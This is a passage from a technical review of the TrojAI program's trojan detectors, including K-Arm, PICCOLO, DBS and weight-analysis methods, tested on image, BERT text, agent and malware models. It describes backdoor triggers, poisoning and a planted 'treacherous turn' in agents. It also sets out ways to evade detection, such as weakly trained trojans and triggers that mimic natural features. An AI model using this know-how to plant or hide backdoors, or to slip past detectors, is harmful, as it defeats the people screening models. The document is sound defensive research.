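Suppose that in 50 seconds one label's mask shrinks from 9,000 to 2,000 and another's shrinks from 1,200 to 1,000. The first scores 140 for its shrink rate plus 50 for its size, a total of 190, and the second scores 4 + 100 = 104. K-Arm continues with the first because its mask is shrinking quickly, even though it is still twice as large. Later, when all the masks shrink slowly, size matters more and K-Arm tends to pick the label with the smallest mask. In 30% of rounds it picks a label at random regardless of score, so that one that started badly can still be chosen.

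Before searching for global triggers, K-Arm uses a quick check to rule out most of the possible target labels. Poisoned training pictures show ordinary signs under the target label, so the network tends to associate the signs slightly with that label even without the trigger. K-Arm therefore keeps only labels that rank in the top quarter of the network's scores for at least 65% of the clean pictures. On networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, this left about 20 labels to search. K-Arm then took under four minutes per model, compared with about 61 hours for Neural Cleanse, and classified all 14 models correctly.

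Reese and colleagues reported an overall saving of 62–99% of the scanning time of Neural Cleanse and ABS. In TrojAI, this saving determined whether a detector could compete, since Neural Cleanse ran out of time on the test server in all four rounds.

### Why false alarms were the main trouble

A faster search does not help with clean models that contain small masks of their own. Shen and colleagues describe a clean model from the February 2021 round in which a small patch made the network classify class 4 signs as class 20. The two signs were similar, and the patch resembled the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported a trojan in this model.

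Running more searches makes this worse. Suppose that each pair of classes in a clean model has a 0.2% chance of producing a deceptively small mask, independently of the others. With 5 classes there are 20 pairs, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4%. With 23 classes there are 506 pairs, and the chance is about 64%. A more exhaustive detector is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Shen and colleagues thought that Neural Cleanse lost accuracy partly because it searched so extensively for triggers on labels that had none.

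Researchers call such a weakness a natural trojan if a model acquires it in ordinary training. An attacker might exploit this flaw, but the detector had to determine whether somebody had planted a trojan. Purdue's researchers developed two ways to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones.

The first is a symmetry test inside K-Arm. If two signs are naturally similar, a small patch should turn either one into the other. In the clean model above, the patches that turned class 20 into class 4 and class 4 into class 20 were about equally small. A planted trojan normally works in only one direction. In one trojaned model, a tiny trigger turned class 13 into class 1, but the reverse was much harder. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and treats a large difference as a sign of a trojan.

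Shen and colleagues measured how much each component contributed, using the published training models except those with filter triggers. The table gives the ROC-AUC, with the average seconds per model in brackets.

| Detector | Aug 2020 | Dec 2020 | Feb 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, continuing only the most promising searches | 0.54 (3,708) | 0.61 (3,483) | 0.55 (3,210) |
| K-Arm | 0.77 (1,957) | 0.80 (1,740) | 0.81 (1,624) |
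| K-Arm with the preliminary check | 0.76 (141) | 0.80 (166) | 0.79 (111) |
| K-Arm with the preliminary check and symmetry test | 0.89 (341) | 0.91 (291) | 0.89 (204) |

The symmetry test added 0.10 to 0.13 in each round, which suggests that natural similarities between signs caused a large share of the errors, even in December and February, after the evaluators had introduced adversarial training. One likely reason is that this training protected the networks against faint changes spread across the picture, whereas a natural trigger is a strong change to a few pixels.

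Ex-Ray, the second method, checks a patch that another detector has already found by comparing activity inside the network rather than the sizes of two masks. If the patch turns class V into class T, Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest group of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, meaning that swapping those neurons' values between V and T pictures also swaps the labels the network gives them. It then does the same for V pictures with and without the patch. If the two groups of neurons overlap substantially, the patch supplies features that the network normally uses to distinguish V from T, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural. Reese and colleagues illustrate the idea with two people who differ only in their noses. Giving one the other's nose swaps their identities, but the nose is a natural feature rather than a trojan.

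Ex-Ray improved accuracy by 17–41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2–15% for a detector from SRI. However, if an attacker chose a trigger that resembles a natural feature of the target class, Ex-Ray might classify the trojan as harmless.

### TopoTrigger and FeatureRE: looking for better candidates

The objective in Neural Cleanse measures only a mask's total size, so fifty scattered pixels count the same as fifty in one solid patch, although only the patch looks like something an attacker would stick on a sign. SRI's TopoTrigger adds a penalty for masks in many separate pieces. This pushes the search towards compact shapes and away from the speckled patterns typical of adversarial examples.

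TopoTrigger also runs the search several times, favouring candidates that differ from earlier ones in shape and colour. This improves the odds of finding the real trigger when the target label is unknown. A small neural network then classifies the model as trojaned or clean, based on the candidates' shapes, colours and connectedness, and on how reliably they change labels.

TopoTrigger clearly outperformed other published methods on the June 2020 and February 2021 data, and both additions helped in tests. But its final step must learn from models already known to be trojaned or clean. Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these models. This favoured TopoTrigger in the early image rounds, which had large training sets.

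Looking for a compact trigger or a fixed mask does not help detect filters. A sepia filter changes a blue pixel and a white pixel by different amounts, so no single mask and pattern can describe its effect on every picture. Shen and colleagues excluded filters from the scope of K-Arm's basic method. *TAD* (2021) describes a detector that searches for both patches and filters, and reports an AUC of 0.91 on TrojAI's public models at an average of 7.1 minutes per model.

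FeatureRE, another method from the Purdue group, looks for the trigger in the network's internal values, which researchers call feature space. It is based on the idea that pictures with the trigger may have little in common as pixels but produce similar internal values. In a layer with only three values, for example, ordinary pictures might vary in the first two and have a third value near 0, while pictures with the trigger all have a third value near 5, whatever they show. The points whose third value is 5 form a flat plane, and the equivalent in a layer with thousands of values is called a hyperplane. FeatureRE searches for a way to transform pictures so that they all fall on one such hyperplane and the network gives them the attacker's label.

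Reese and colleagues report that FeatureRE achieved 93% detection accuracy on standard academic datasets, across several attacks, including one that subtly warps the image. These attacks used a broader range of triggers than TrojAI's polygons and filters, but the tests were not blind tests on NIST's server.

### The scores

Reese and colleagues list the results of three teams that used trigger inversion. Purdue and Indiana University worked under Perspecta Labs. The table gives ROC-AUC, with cross-entropy in brackets.

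| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | not listed | not listed |
| Aug 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| Dec 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| Feb 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |

Purdue met the program's original cross-entropy target of 0.347 in all four rounds, and SRI met it in the last. Shen and colleagues, writing before the final report, gave K-Arm a score of 0.35 for August, just short of the target. SRI's lead over Purdue in February may be due to chance, because with 288 test models, half of them trojaned, an AUC of about 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.02.

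Trigger inversion did not work well for every team that tried it. Indiana's cross-entropy in August was 6.19, nine times worse than the score for answering 0.5 every time, which suggests that it made many confident errors.

Purdue's AUC hardly changed between June and February, although the models became much more varied and the triggers more complicated, so the detectors evidently improved about as fast as the tests became harder. But their AUC did not get past roughly 0.9, perhaps because K-Arm's search did not always single out the attacker's target label. Among the trojaned training models that Shen and colleagues sampled, that label had the smallest mask at the end of the search in only about 90%.

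An AUC of 0.9 was strong for a blind test and much better than the published detectors achieved on the same server, where ABS scored between 0.48 and 0.70. But K-Arm with the symmetry test still misclassified about one model in ten, too many for screening a large repository where trojans are rare. Performers also showed that an attacker can design trojans that evade gradient-based trigger inversion, the approach behind all these detectors.

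In *Round5 is Now Live*, TrojAI (2021) announced on 24 February that the next models would classify text instead of images.

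## 2021 to 2022: Text classifiers, where a trigger is a word

The image detectors search for a trigger by changing the input in small steps, which does not work on text. A pixel's value can go from 200 to 201, but there is no word halfway between "film" and "chair".

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a 2018 Google model that the evaluators used in these rounds, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of numbers (768 in BERT) that the model uses in all its later calculations. A detector can calculate how a small change in an embedding would affect the output, but it cannot do the same for a token, because the order of tokens in the table is arbitrary and token 5,001 may be unrelated to token 5,000.

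A defender could look for a one-token trigger by trying every token in BERT's vocabulary, but there are about 932 million possible sequences of two tokens and 28 trillion of three. The defender could instead search over embeddings, without limiting the search to those of real tokens. However, *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that models train only on the embeddings of real tokens, so their behaviour on other values is largely undefined. An unrestricted search soon finds values that produce the target label in both clean and trojaned models, but those values don't match any word.

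### The five text rounds

The models in the first text round, in March 2021, classified reviews from IMDb and Amazon as positive or negative. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* gives three examples of triggers: the character "^", the word "cromulent" and the sentence "I watched an 8D movie." Triggers had to be neutral, since adding "terrible" to a favourable review could change even a clean model's answer. The evaluators therefore tried each trigger on 100 clean models first. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the relevant class and required the trojan to work at least 95% of the time. As in the image rounds, some triggers worked only on one class or only in one location, which for text was the first or second half.

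Reese and colleagues found that random words made more precise triggers but were easier to notice, while common phrases blended in but could set off the trojan by accident. The program did not try changes of writing style or other triggers that alter a whole text, as a colour filter alters a whole image.

On 3 May, in *Round7 is Live on the Leaderboard*, TrojAI (2021) opened a round on named-entity recognition, in which a model labels the words that name people, places or organisations. The September models did extractive question answering, in which a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. Some of their triggers worked only when placed in the question. The last round, described in NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, mixed all three tasks, so each detector had to handle all of them.

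| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Apr 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| May 2021 | Named entities | 192 | 384 | 384 |
| Sep 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| Jan 2022 | All three | 210 | 420 | 420 |

An error in packaging the March data put triggers into some models labelled clean, including 47 of the 504 test models. If half of the test models had clean labels, almost one in five of those labels was wrong. Even a detector that recognised every trojan would then have had an AUC of about 0.91. The best reported scores for the round are higher, so the evaluators may have calculated them on corrected data. NIST now suggests using the April models instead.

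### PICCOLO: a probability for every word

PICCOLO, from the Purdue group that built K-Arm, searches for an unknown trigger word by representing it as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose each word's embedding had only two numbers, with "film" at (4, 0) and "cromulent" at (0, 2). A word that is 50% "film" and 50% "cromulent" would then have the embedding (2, 1). Raising the share of "cromulent" to 60% moves it to (1.6, 1.2). Because small changes in the probabilities cause small changes in the model's input, the search can proceed in small steps.

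Reese and colleagues describe the method in outline:

1. PICCOLO converts the model into a form that accepts such mixtures. It replaces the step that splits words into tokens with matrix multiplications. When one word has a probability of 1, the converted model behaves exactly like the original.
2. It inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences.
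3. It takes the words with the highest probabilities as candidates for words in the trigger.
4. It tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of these candidates, and reports a trojan if so.

The last step is necessary because the trigger's length is unknown and the search rarely recovers all of it. For the trigger "I watched an 8D movie", the search might find only "8D" and "watched", which might not change the label reliably. Rather than requiring a label change, PICCOLO checks whether the model's internal summary of a sentence encodes the presence of the candidate word, and whether the final classifier relies on that information. A clean sentiment model may also encode that a review contains "8D", but this should have little influence on whether it classifies the review as positive.

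The Purdue group evaluated PICCOLO on 3,839 models, of which 1,932 had trojans. The models came from three TrojAI text rounds and from two published attacks whose triggers vary from sentence to sentence. PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was around 0.9 for all of these attacks. It also ranked first on the leaderboard in April and May 2021.

### DBS: forcing a mixture towards one token

Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), a later method from the same group, tries to recover usable trigger tokens. It searches for ten tokens at once, treating each as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The search may settle on a mixture containing a little of every token, which produces the target label but corresponds to no real token.

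DBS controls this with the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If the search has given token j the number wⱼ, its share of the mixture is

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ / λ) ÷ Σₖ exp(wₖ / λ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and λ is called the temperature. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with the numbers 2, 1 and 0. Lowering the temperature changes their shares as follows:

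| Temperature λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 0.125 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | almost 0 |

The numbers 2, 1 and 0 stay the same. At a temperature of 2 the mixture is about half A, and at 0.125 it is practically the single token A.

DBS starts at a high temperature. A low one would guarantee real tokens, but the search would be close to jumping from word to word again and would often get stuck on a wrong one. DBS then checks its progress at regular intervals. If the loss is low, meaning that the current mixture reliably produces the target label, DBS halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five (from 0.25 to 1.25, for example), up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the numbers.

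DBS can detect when a better answer exists elsewhere, which most searches of this kind cannot do. The attacker trained the model to give the target label whenever the trigger is present, so the true trigger must have a low loss at every temperature. A high loss means that the search has gone wrong.

DBS reports a trojan if the loss of the best trigger it finds is below a threshold. For sentiment models, it also runs the search against a second, clean model to make sure that the recovered words are neutral. Otherwise it could mistake insults for a trigger, since they make a review negative even without a trojan.

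Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 40 models per task, removing each part of its temperature schedule separately. Without the falling temperature, accuracy dropped from 93–98% to about 60%, mostly because of false alarms. Without the option of returning to a higher temperature, DBS missed more trojans and its accuracy was 85–90%.

### How well DBS worked

Shen and colleagues evaluated DBS on models from the April, May and September 2021 rounds. They report a total of 1,584 models, but the sets they list add up to 1,548. On the test sets, DBS correctly classified 95% of the sentiment models, 92% of the named-entity models and 91% of the question-answering models. The best alternative, a method for creating adversarial text that they adapted to search for triggers, correctly classified 85%, 90% and 78%. DBS took three to ten minutes per model on one graphics processor.

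The other 120 models came from three academic attacks with less obvious triggers. Accuracy was 95% when the trigger was a particular sentence structure and 100% when it was a pattern of word substitutions. It was 87.5% for an attack that works only when all the words of a phrase are present, so the search has fewer partial matches to guide it. These three figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since Shen and colleagues seem to have chosen the thresholds after seeing how the scores separated.

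A recovered trigger can also help remove the trojan. Shen and colleagues added the triggers that DBS had found to some training sentences, kept the correct labels, and used this data to train 60 trojaned models further. They reported that average ASR fell from 0.987 to 0.058, though their figures for the separate tasks imply that it started at 0.978. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most two percentage points. This is good evidence that DBS had found something close to the real triggers, because training on unrelated words in the same way would probably have left the trojans in place. But the repair used 10% of the original training data, which a buyer would not normally have.

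An attacker who knows about DBS can weaken it by training the trojan less thoroughly, so that the trigger no longer has a very low loss. In a test, detection accuracy was still 80–85% for trojans that worked about 80% of the time, but it fell to 55–65%, not much better than guessing, for those that worked 43–53% of the time. Shen and colleagues considered such an attack ineffective. That seems too favorable to the detector, since a trigger that gets a message past a filter about half the time could be quite useful to someone who can send the message twice.

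### The blind scores

On NIST's server, the Purdue detectors did slightly better on text than they had on images. The table gives the ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each team, with cross-entropy in brackets.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2021 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | not listed |
| Apr 2021 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | not listed |
| May 2021 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | not listed |
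| Sep 2021 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | not listed |
| Jan 2022 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |

The best score in each round was between 0.92 and 0.95, and Purdue met the original cross-entropy target of 0.347 in every round. After March, the other listed teams scored between 0.75 and 0.85.

Indiana's score fell from 0.95 in March to 0.79 in April, even though the models did the same task in both rounds. The main change was the much smaller training set, and Indiana's March detector may have depended on having many labelled examples. DBS needs labelled examples only to set its threshold. In their own evaluation, Shen and colleagues used a quarter of each training set for this, which is 12 models for the April round.

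### Attention and output signatures

SRI and its university partners also looked for signs of a trojan that do not require reconstructing the trigger, including signs in the model's attention. Transformers such as BERT repeatedly update each token's internal values by taking a weighted average over the tokens in the sentence. The weights, called attention, add up to 1. In "the plot was dull", the update for "plot" might give "dull" a weight of 0.6. Reese and colleagues report that in trojaned BERT models, the trigger token draws attention regardless of the context. If "cromulent" is the trigger, the update for "plot" may give most of the weight to "cromulent" instead.

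This suggests a simple test of inserting many neutral words and checking whether any of them attracts an abnormal amount of attention. AttenTD, a detector that does this, performed poorly on the sentiment models of January 2022, with an AUC of 0.60. In *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) attribute this to noise in the attention weights and the amount of computation the method requires.

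The detector TABDet uses only the model's outputs. In one example, the trigger is the word "really" in the sentence "Today is really a good day." A clean model assigns the correct label, positive, a probability of 0.9999, while the trojaned model assigns it 0.0026. Since the defender does not know the trigger, TABDet tries 62,599 five-word phrases from Google Books. It inserts each phrase near the beginning and near the end of eight clean texts, which makes about a million inputs per model.

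None of the phrases needs to match the trigger exactly. Lyu and colleagues found that two words from a longer trigger were often enough to activate the trojan. In trojaned sentiment models, the full trigger cut accuracy on the affected class from 97% to 2%, and a two-word fragment cut it to 20%.

Very few of the phrases will have any effect, so an average over all of them would hide the signal. Suppose that 60 phrases lower the logarithm of the correct label's probability to −6 and the rest leave it at 0. The average is then about −0.006, which looks normal, but the lowest 60 values are clearly abnormal. TABDet therefore describes the whole distribution of outputs by its quantiles, the values below which given shares of the results fall, and places most of them near the two extremes. It adds a histogram, which counts the results in each range.

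This summary has the same length for every task, although a sentiment model produces 32 numbers per phrase and a named-entity model 228. One small neural network can therefore learn from all three kinds of model at once. Lyu and colleagues trained it on the 210 published models of the January 2022 round and tested it on 210 others, with the following AUCs:

| Detector | Sentiment | Question answering | Named entities |
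|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 0.87 | not applicable | 0.72 |
| TABDet, trained on one task | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| TABDet, trained on all three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Training on all three tasks clearly did not hurt performance, but the evidence that it helped comes mainly from 68 sentiment models, since the gains of 0.01 on the other tasks are too small to mean much. The comparison with PICCOLO may also be a little unfair, because Lyu and colleagues ran it with default settings, while Purdue's own entry scored 0.92 on the whole round.

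TABDet reached an overall AUC of 0.94, but it needed many labelled models, which Purdue's methods largely did not. The AUC also depended heavily on the choice of phrases, falling to 0.81 when 24,267 two-word phrases replaced the five-word ones. Inserting phrases cannot be expected to reveal a trigger that is a writing style, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that TABDet does not handle such attacks.

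## 2022 to 2024: Object detectors, simulated agents and malware classifiers, and the method of reading the weights

In the second half of 2022, TrojAI began testing trojan detectors on a much wider range of models. Over the next two years, the evaluators added object detectors, simulated agents, and malware classifiers. They also returned to image classification in September 2022 and to question answering in August 2023.

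Trigger inversion must be redesigned for almost every task, because the search depends on what an input looks like and what output the attacker wants. Weight analysis needs much less adapting, since every neural network consists of lists of numbers, whatever its task. All four contracted teams tried some form of weight analysis.

### Triggers that change boxes

An object detector draws a rectangular box around each object in an image and labels it. An attacker can make it mislabel an object, omit a box, draw a box where there is no object, or move a box away from its object. In an example from Reese and colleagues, one zebra in a herd carries a patch, and the trojaned detector misses that zebra but finds all the others. Other triggers sit in the background and affect every object of a class. The evaluators also gave some patches a texture, which made them harder to reconstruct.

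Cheng, Shen and colleagues point out in *ODSCAN* that the two object-detection rounds differed greatly. The August 2022 models used two architectures and were all trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Their trojans only relabelled or deleted boxes. The February 2023 round had three architectures and all four effects. According to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, some of that round's training images showed invented traffic signs on road scenes, as in the early image rounds. Others were aerial photographs, in which a trigger might make the detector miss a roundabout or label it as an airport.

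### Agents that walk into lava

An agent chooses actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts its weights so that its actions earn more reward. The evaluators planted a trojan by changing the reward whenever the trigger was present.

In LavaWorld, the round of July 2023, an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the bottom right. A line of lava with one safe gap lies between them, and stepping into the lava kills the agent. If the agent reaches the goal after t steps out of a permitted T, it earns

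1 − 0.9 × t/T

With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns 0.82, and one that takes 80 earns 0.28. When the trigger was present, the evaluators rewarded the agent for entering lava and gave it nothing for reaching the goal. A trojaned agent therefore crosses safely in normal use and walks into the lava when it observes the trigger.

The agent observes the 7 × 7 squares in front of it as small whole numbers, and the trigger multiplied each number by one constant and added another. That is hard to do in practice, because an attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the sensor and the network. For the August 2023 round, the evaluators scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger. Such a cross rarely occurs by chance, and an attacker would only have to arrange the scene to create one.

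Two rounds in 2024 made the agents' tasks harder. In one, the agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the end. The trigger is a pattern of wall colours that the agent passes before the turn, so the network has to remember it. In the other, a wheeled robot drives to a target while other objects wander around it. If they start to flank or follow the robot in formation, it drives at an obstacle instead.

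The evaluators also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They set up rewards that favoured such a turn, but it never emerged from training alone, although it was easy to plant through poisoning.

### Malware classifiers and correct labels

The cybersecurity rounds mostly used clean-label poisoning. For example, an attacker could give some of the harmless PDF files in a training set an unusual combination of properties, such as 17 pages and no images. The labels would remain correct, but the classifier would learn that this combination indicates a harmless file. The attacker could then give a malicious file the same properties to get it past the classifier.

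The PDF classifiers of December 2022 were networks of two to seven layers. They took 135 features of each file as input, such as the number of pages or JavaScript objects. The evaluators chose triggers using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's output. They took between 3 and 30 of the most influential features and set them to either the most common or the rarest values in the data. They discarded any altered example that no real PDF file could match.

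The other rounds had similar restrictions. For Android apps, the trigger could change only the permissions and hardware that an app requests, which an attacker can edit without breaking the app. For network traffic, it could change only the contents of a packet, not its address information. The network traffic models treated the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28 × 28 grey image and classified it as ordinary traffic or as commands to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. In the August 2024 round, the models identified which packer had been used on a piece of Windows malware. A packer is a tool that compresses and disguises programs. The trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes in the file.

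### Features from the weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tested whether the trojaned models among the September 2022 image classifiers had larger weights than the clean ones, as one might expect because a small trigger has to produce a large change in a model's output. The average size of the weights was no better than chance at distinguishing the two, but a classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time. The weights evidently contained some sign of the trojan other than a larger average size.

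The ICSI team computed many more features. For each layer, or each channel within a layer, its software records the minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread of the weights, along with measures of the shape of their distribution. These figures do not depend on the order of the weights.

It also computes singular values. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which amplifies some input patterns more than others, and the singular values are the amplification factors. One feature based on them is the stable rank:

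stable rank = sum of the squared singular values ÷ square of the largest

If a layer's singular values are 3, 3 and 3, it amplifies three patterns equally and its stable rank is 27/9 = 3. If they are 9, 3 and 3, one pattern dominates and the stable rank falls to 99/81 ≈ 1.2. A trojan that made a layer respond strongly to its trigger could lower the stable rank in this way.

The team then trains a classifier on the features of labelled models. The classifier can be a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. Nobody has to specify in advance what a trojan looks like, so the same procedure works for PDF classifiers and language models.

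### An outlier test on the last layer

A method from the University of California, San Diego, part of the ARM team, can work without labelled models. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class. The score for a class is the sum of the weights in its row, each multiplied by the matching feature value of the image. In most common architectures, the feature values cannot be negative.

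A global trigger has to move images of every class to the target class, whatever other features they have. The target's row therefore tends to accumulate large positive weights, and its sum becomes unusually high. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier in a small sample, can show whether the sum is suspicious:

Q = gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour ÷ range of all the values

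Suppose a model with five classes has row sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.6. The gap is 2.6 − 1.3 = 1.3 and the range is 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6, so Q is 1.3/1.6 = 0.81. For five values, the cut-off at 95% confidence is 0.71, so the test flags the model. If the highest sum were 1.6 instead, Q would be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the model would pass.

The test is quick but easy to defeat. With two target classes, the row sums might be 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.5 and 2.6. The gap between the two largest is then only 0.1, and Q falls to 0.06. A class-conditional trigger may not raise any row sum much, because it has to work on only one class. Row sums also vary naturally between architectures, so the San Diego researchers suggested using labelled models to set a better threshold.

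### Classifying the weights themselves

The linear method, developed mainly at Peraton Labs, skips summary statistics and uses individual weights as features. It works only on models with the same architecture, so that each weight has a counterpart in every other model. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, the pretrained model from which all the others came, and divide each layer's differences by their standard deviation.
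2. Find the 25 groups of weights that best separate clean from trojaned models. Without this step, a vocabulary table with 20 million weights could crowd out a small layer with 64 more informative ones.
3. Within those groups, keep the 1,000 weights whose individual AUCs are furthest from 0.5.
4. Train a logistic regression, which gives each of these weights a coefficient and turns the total into a probability.

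With only two weights, x₁ and x₂, the last step would calculate

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + b)))

where training has set the coefficients c₁ and c₂ and the constant b. Suppose that c₁ is 0.8, c₂ is −0.5 and b is −1, and a model has the values 2 and −1. The total is 1.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, and the probability of a trojan is 0.75.

Subtracting the reference helps only in combination with the division, because subtraction alone moves all the models by the same amount and so cannot make them easier to separate. If fine-tuning moves three weights by 0.001, −0.002 and 0.003 in one model and by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03 in another, the two sets of changes are identical after division. The classifier therefore receives only the direction of the changes, not their size. On the August 2023 question-answering models, the linear method scored 0.97 with a reference model and 0.90 without one.

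The method generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture. With fewer models, picking 1,000 weights out of millions is risky because many weights will separate clean models from trojaned ones by chance. In a network with 40 million weights and no trojan signal, tens of thousands of weights would have an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 across 20 clean and 20 trojaned models, but only a handful would across 50 of each. The January 2022 text round provided about 23 models for each combination of task and architecture, and the method did poorly on many of these combinations. Even after its developers added the released test models to the training set, the average AUC on the holdout models was only 0.77.

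### Sorting the weights

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same outputs, but its weights are in different positions. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly keep the same order, but in models trained from scratch, weights in the same position do not correspond to each other.

The linear method makes models comparable by sorting each layer's weights by value. If one network has the weights 4.0, 0.3 and −1.2, and another has 0.3, −1.2 and 4.0, both have −1.2, 0.3 and 4.0 after sorting. The last position always holds the largest weight. Sorting loses the information about which neurons each weight connects.

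The developers tested sorting on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate academic competition in 2022 whose organisers trained all the models from scratch. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of German traffic signs. It did not help on fine-tuned models. In one comparison on the September 2022 image classifiers, sorting lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.0 to 0.80, although the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on NIST's server.

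SRI designed neural networks that read another network's weights and give the same answer regardless of how that network's neurons are ordered. On the PDF classifiers, a version that read the raw weights scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that read histograms of them. But the raw-weight version needed too much memory for larger models. A graphics processor with 24 GB could not run it on even ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights.

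### What the weights revealed

The table shows the ROC-AUC of the ICSI and linear methods, along with the average model size in each round, calculated from the totals in the final report.

| Round | Average model size | ICSI | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, Aug 2022 | 149 MB | not listed | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, Sep 2022 | 145 MB | not listed | 0.99 |
| PDF malware, Dec 2022 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | not listed |
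| Object detectors, Feb 2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| LavaWorld agents, Jul 2023 | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, Aug 2023 | 572 MB | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Agents with random lava, Aug 2023 | 69 MB | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Android malware, Nov 2023 | 8 MB | 0.99 | not listed |
| Botnet traffic, Feb 2024 (round 18) | 61 MB | 0.72 | not listed |

Most of these scores are higher than any that trigger inversion achieved on the early image classifiers, and weight analysis is also much faster. ICSI's software took about ten minutes to analyze the whole set of PDF classifiers. The 2023 object detectors were an exception and took 34 hours, because the team extracted so many features and singular values from them.

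On the botnet models, ICSI's detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by always answering 0.5, so it was confidently wrong about some models. The small number of labelled models may be one reason for the poor score, as the February 2024 round provided only 48, compared with 120 in the Android round.

A high score from the weights also gives a buyer little to act on, because it is only a probability that the model contains a trojan. Trigger inversion produces a trigger that anyone can paste onto an image to see whether the output changes. The Indiana University team pointed out that an attacker could adjust the weights to avoid detection, and proposed using weight analysis to screen models quickly and trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones.

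### From 0.96 to 0.52

The linear method's AUC fell from 0.96 on the 2022 object detectors to 0.52, close to guessing, on the 2023 ones. Its developers attribute the drop to the hidden test models, which had different triggers from the published training models and came from a different distribution.

Different triggers alone may not explain it. The developers had trained 400 small models from scratch to classify pictures of clothing, using either a checkerboard or a faint watermark as the trigger. They trained the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. With sorting, it scored between 0.83 and 1.0, so the method can work on a new trigger if the models are otherwise alike.

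The 2023 models were also trained on different kinds of images, and their trojans had four effects instead of two. The 2022 round had 144 training models in two architectures, or 72 of each. The 2023 round had 121 in three, or about 40 of each, which is fewer than the 50 the method generally needs. (NIST's dataset page lists 128 training models for 2023.) ICSI did better with summary statistics, but its score of 0.75 was still its second-lowest.

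The rounds do not show how much each difference contributed, but the method's high scores clearly depended on having many labelled models very similar to the ones under test. A buyer with one unfamiliar model would have to train dozens of clean and trojaned versions of it and guess how the attacker had made the original.

### Why larger models are harder

ICSI also compared models of different sizes, using the same dataset and type of trigger, and found that detection accuracy fell as the models grew. The likely reason is that larger networks have more spare capacity, which is capacity the main task does not need. Suppose a small network can hold a trojan only by changing ten weights by 0.5 each, while a large one can spread the same total change over 1,000 weights, at 0.005 each. If weights ordinarily vary by about 0.1 between clean models, only the changes in the small network would stand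 out. A classifier could add up the small changes in the large network, but it would first have to learn from labelled models which weights to check.

Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told participants that the new object detectors had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, which is another possible reason for the fall to 0.52. The linear method's developers saw a similar pattern in question answering, where trojans were easier to detect in two compact language models than in the larger RoBERTa. They suggested that organisations could make trojans easier to spot by using models no larger than the task requires.

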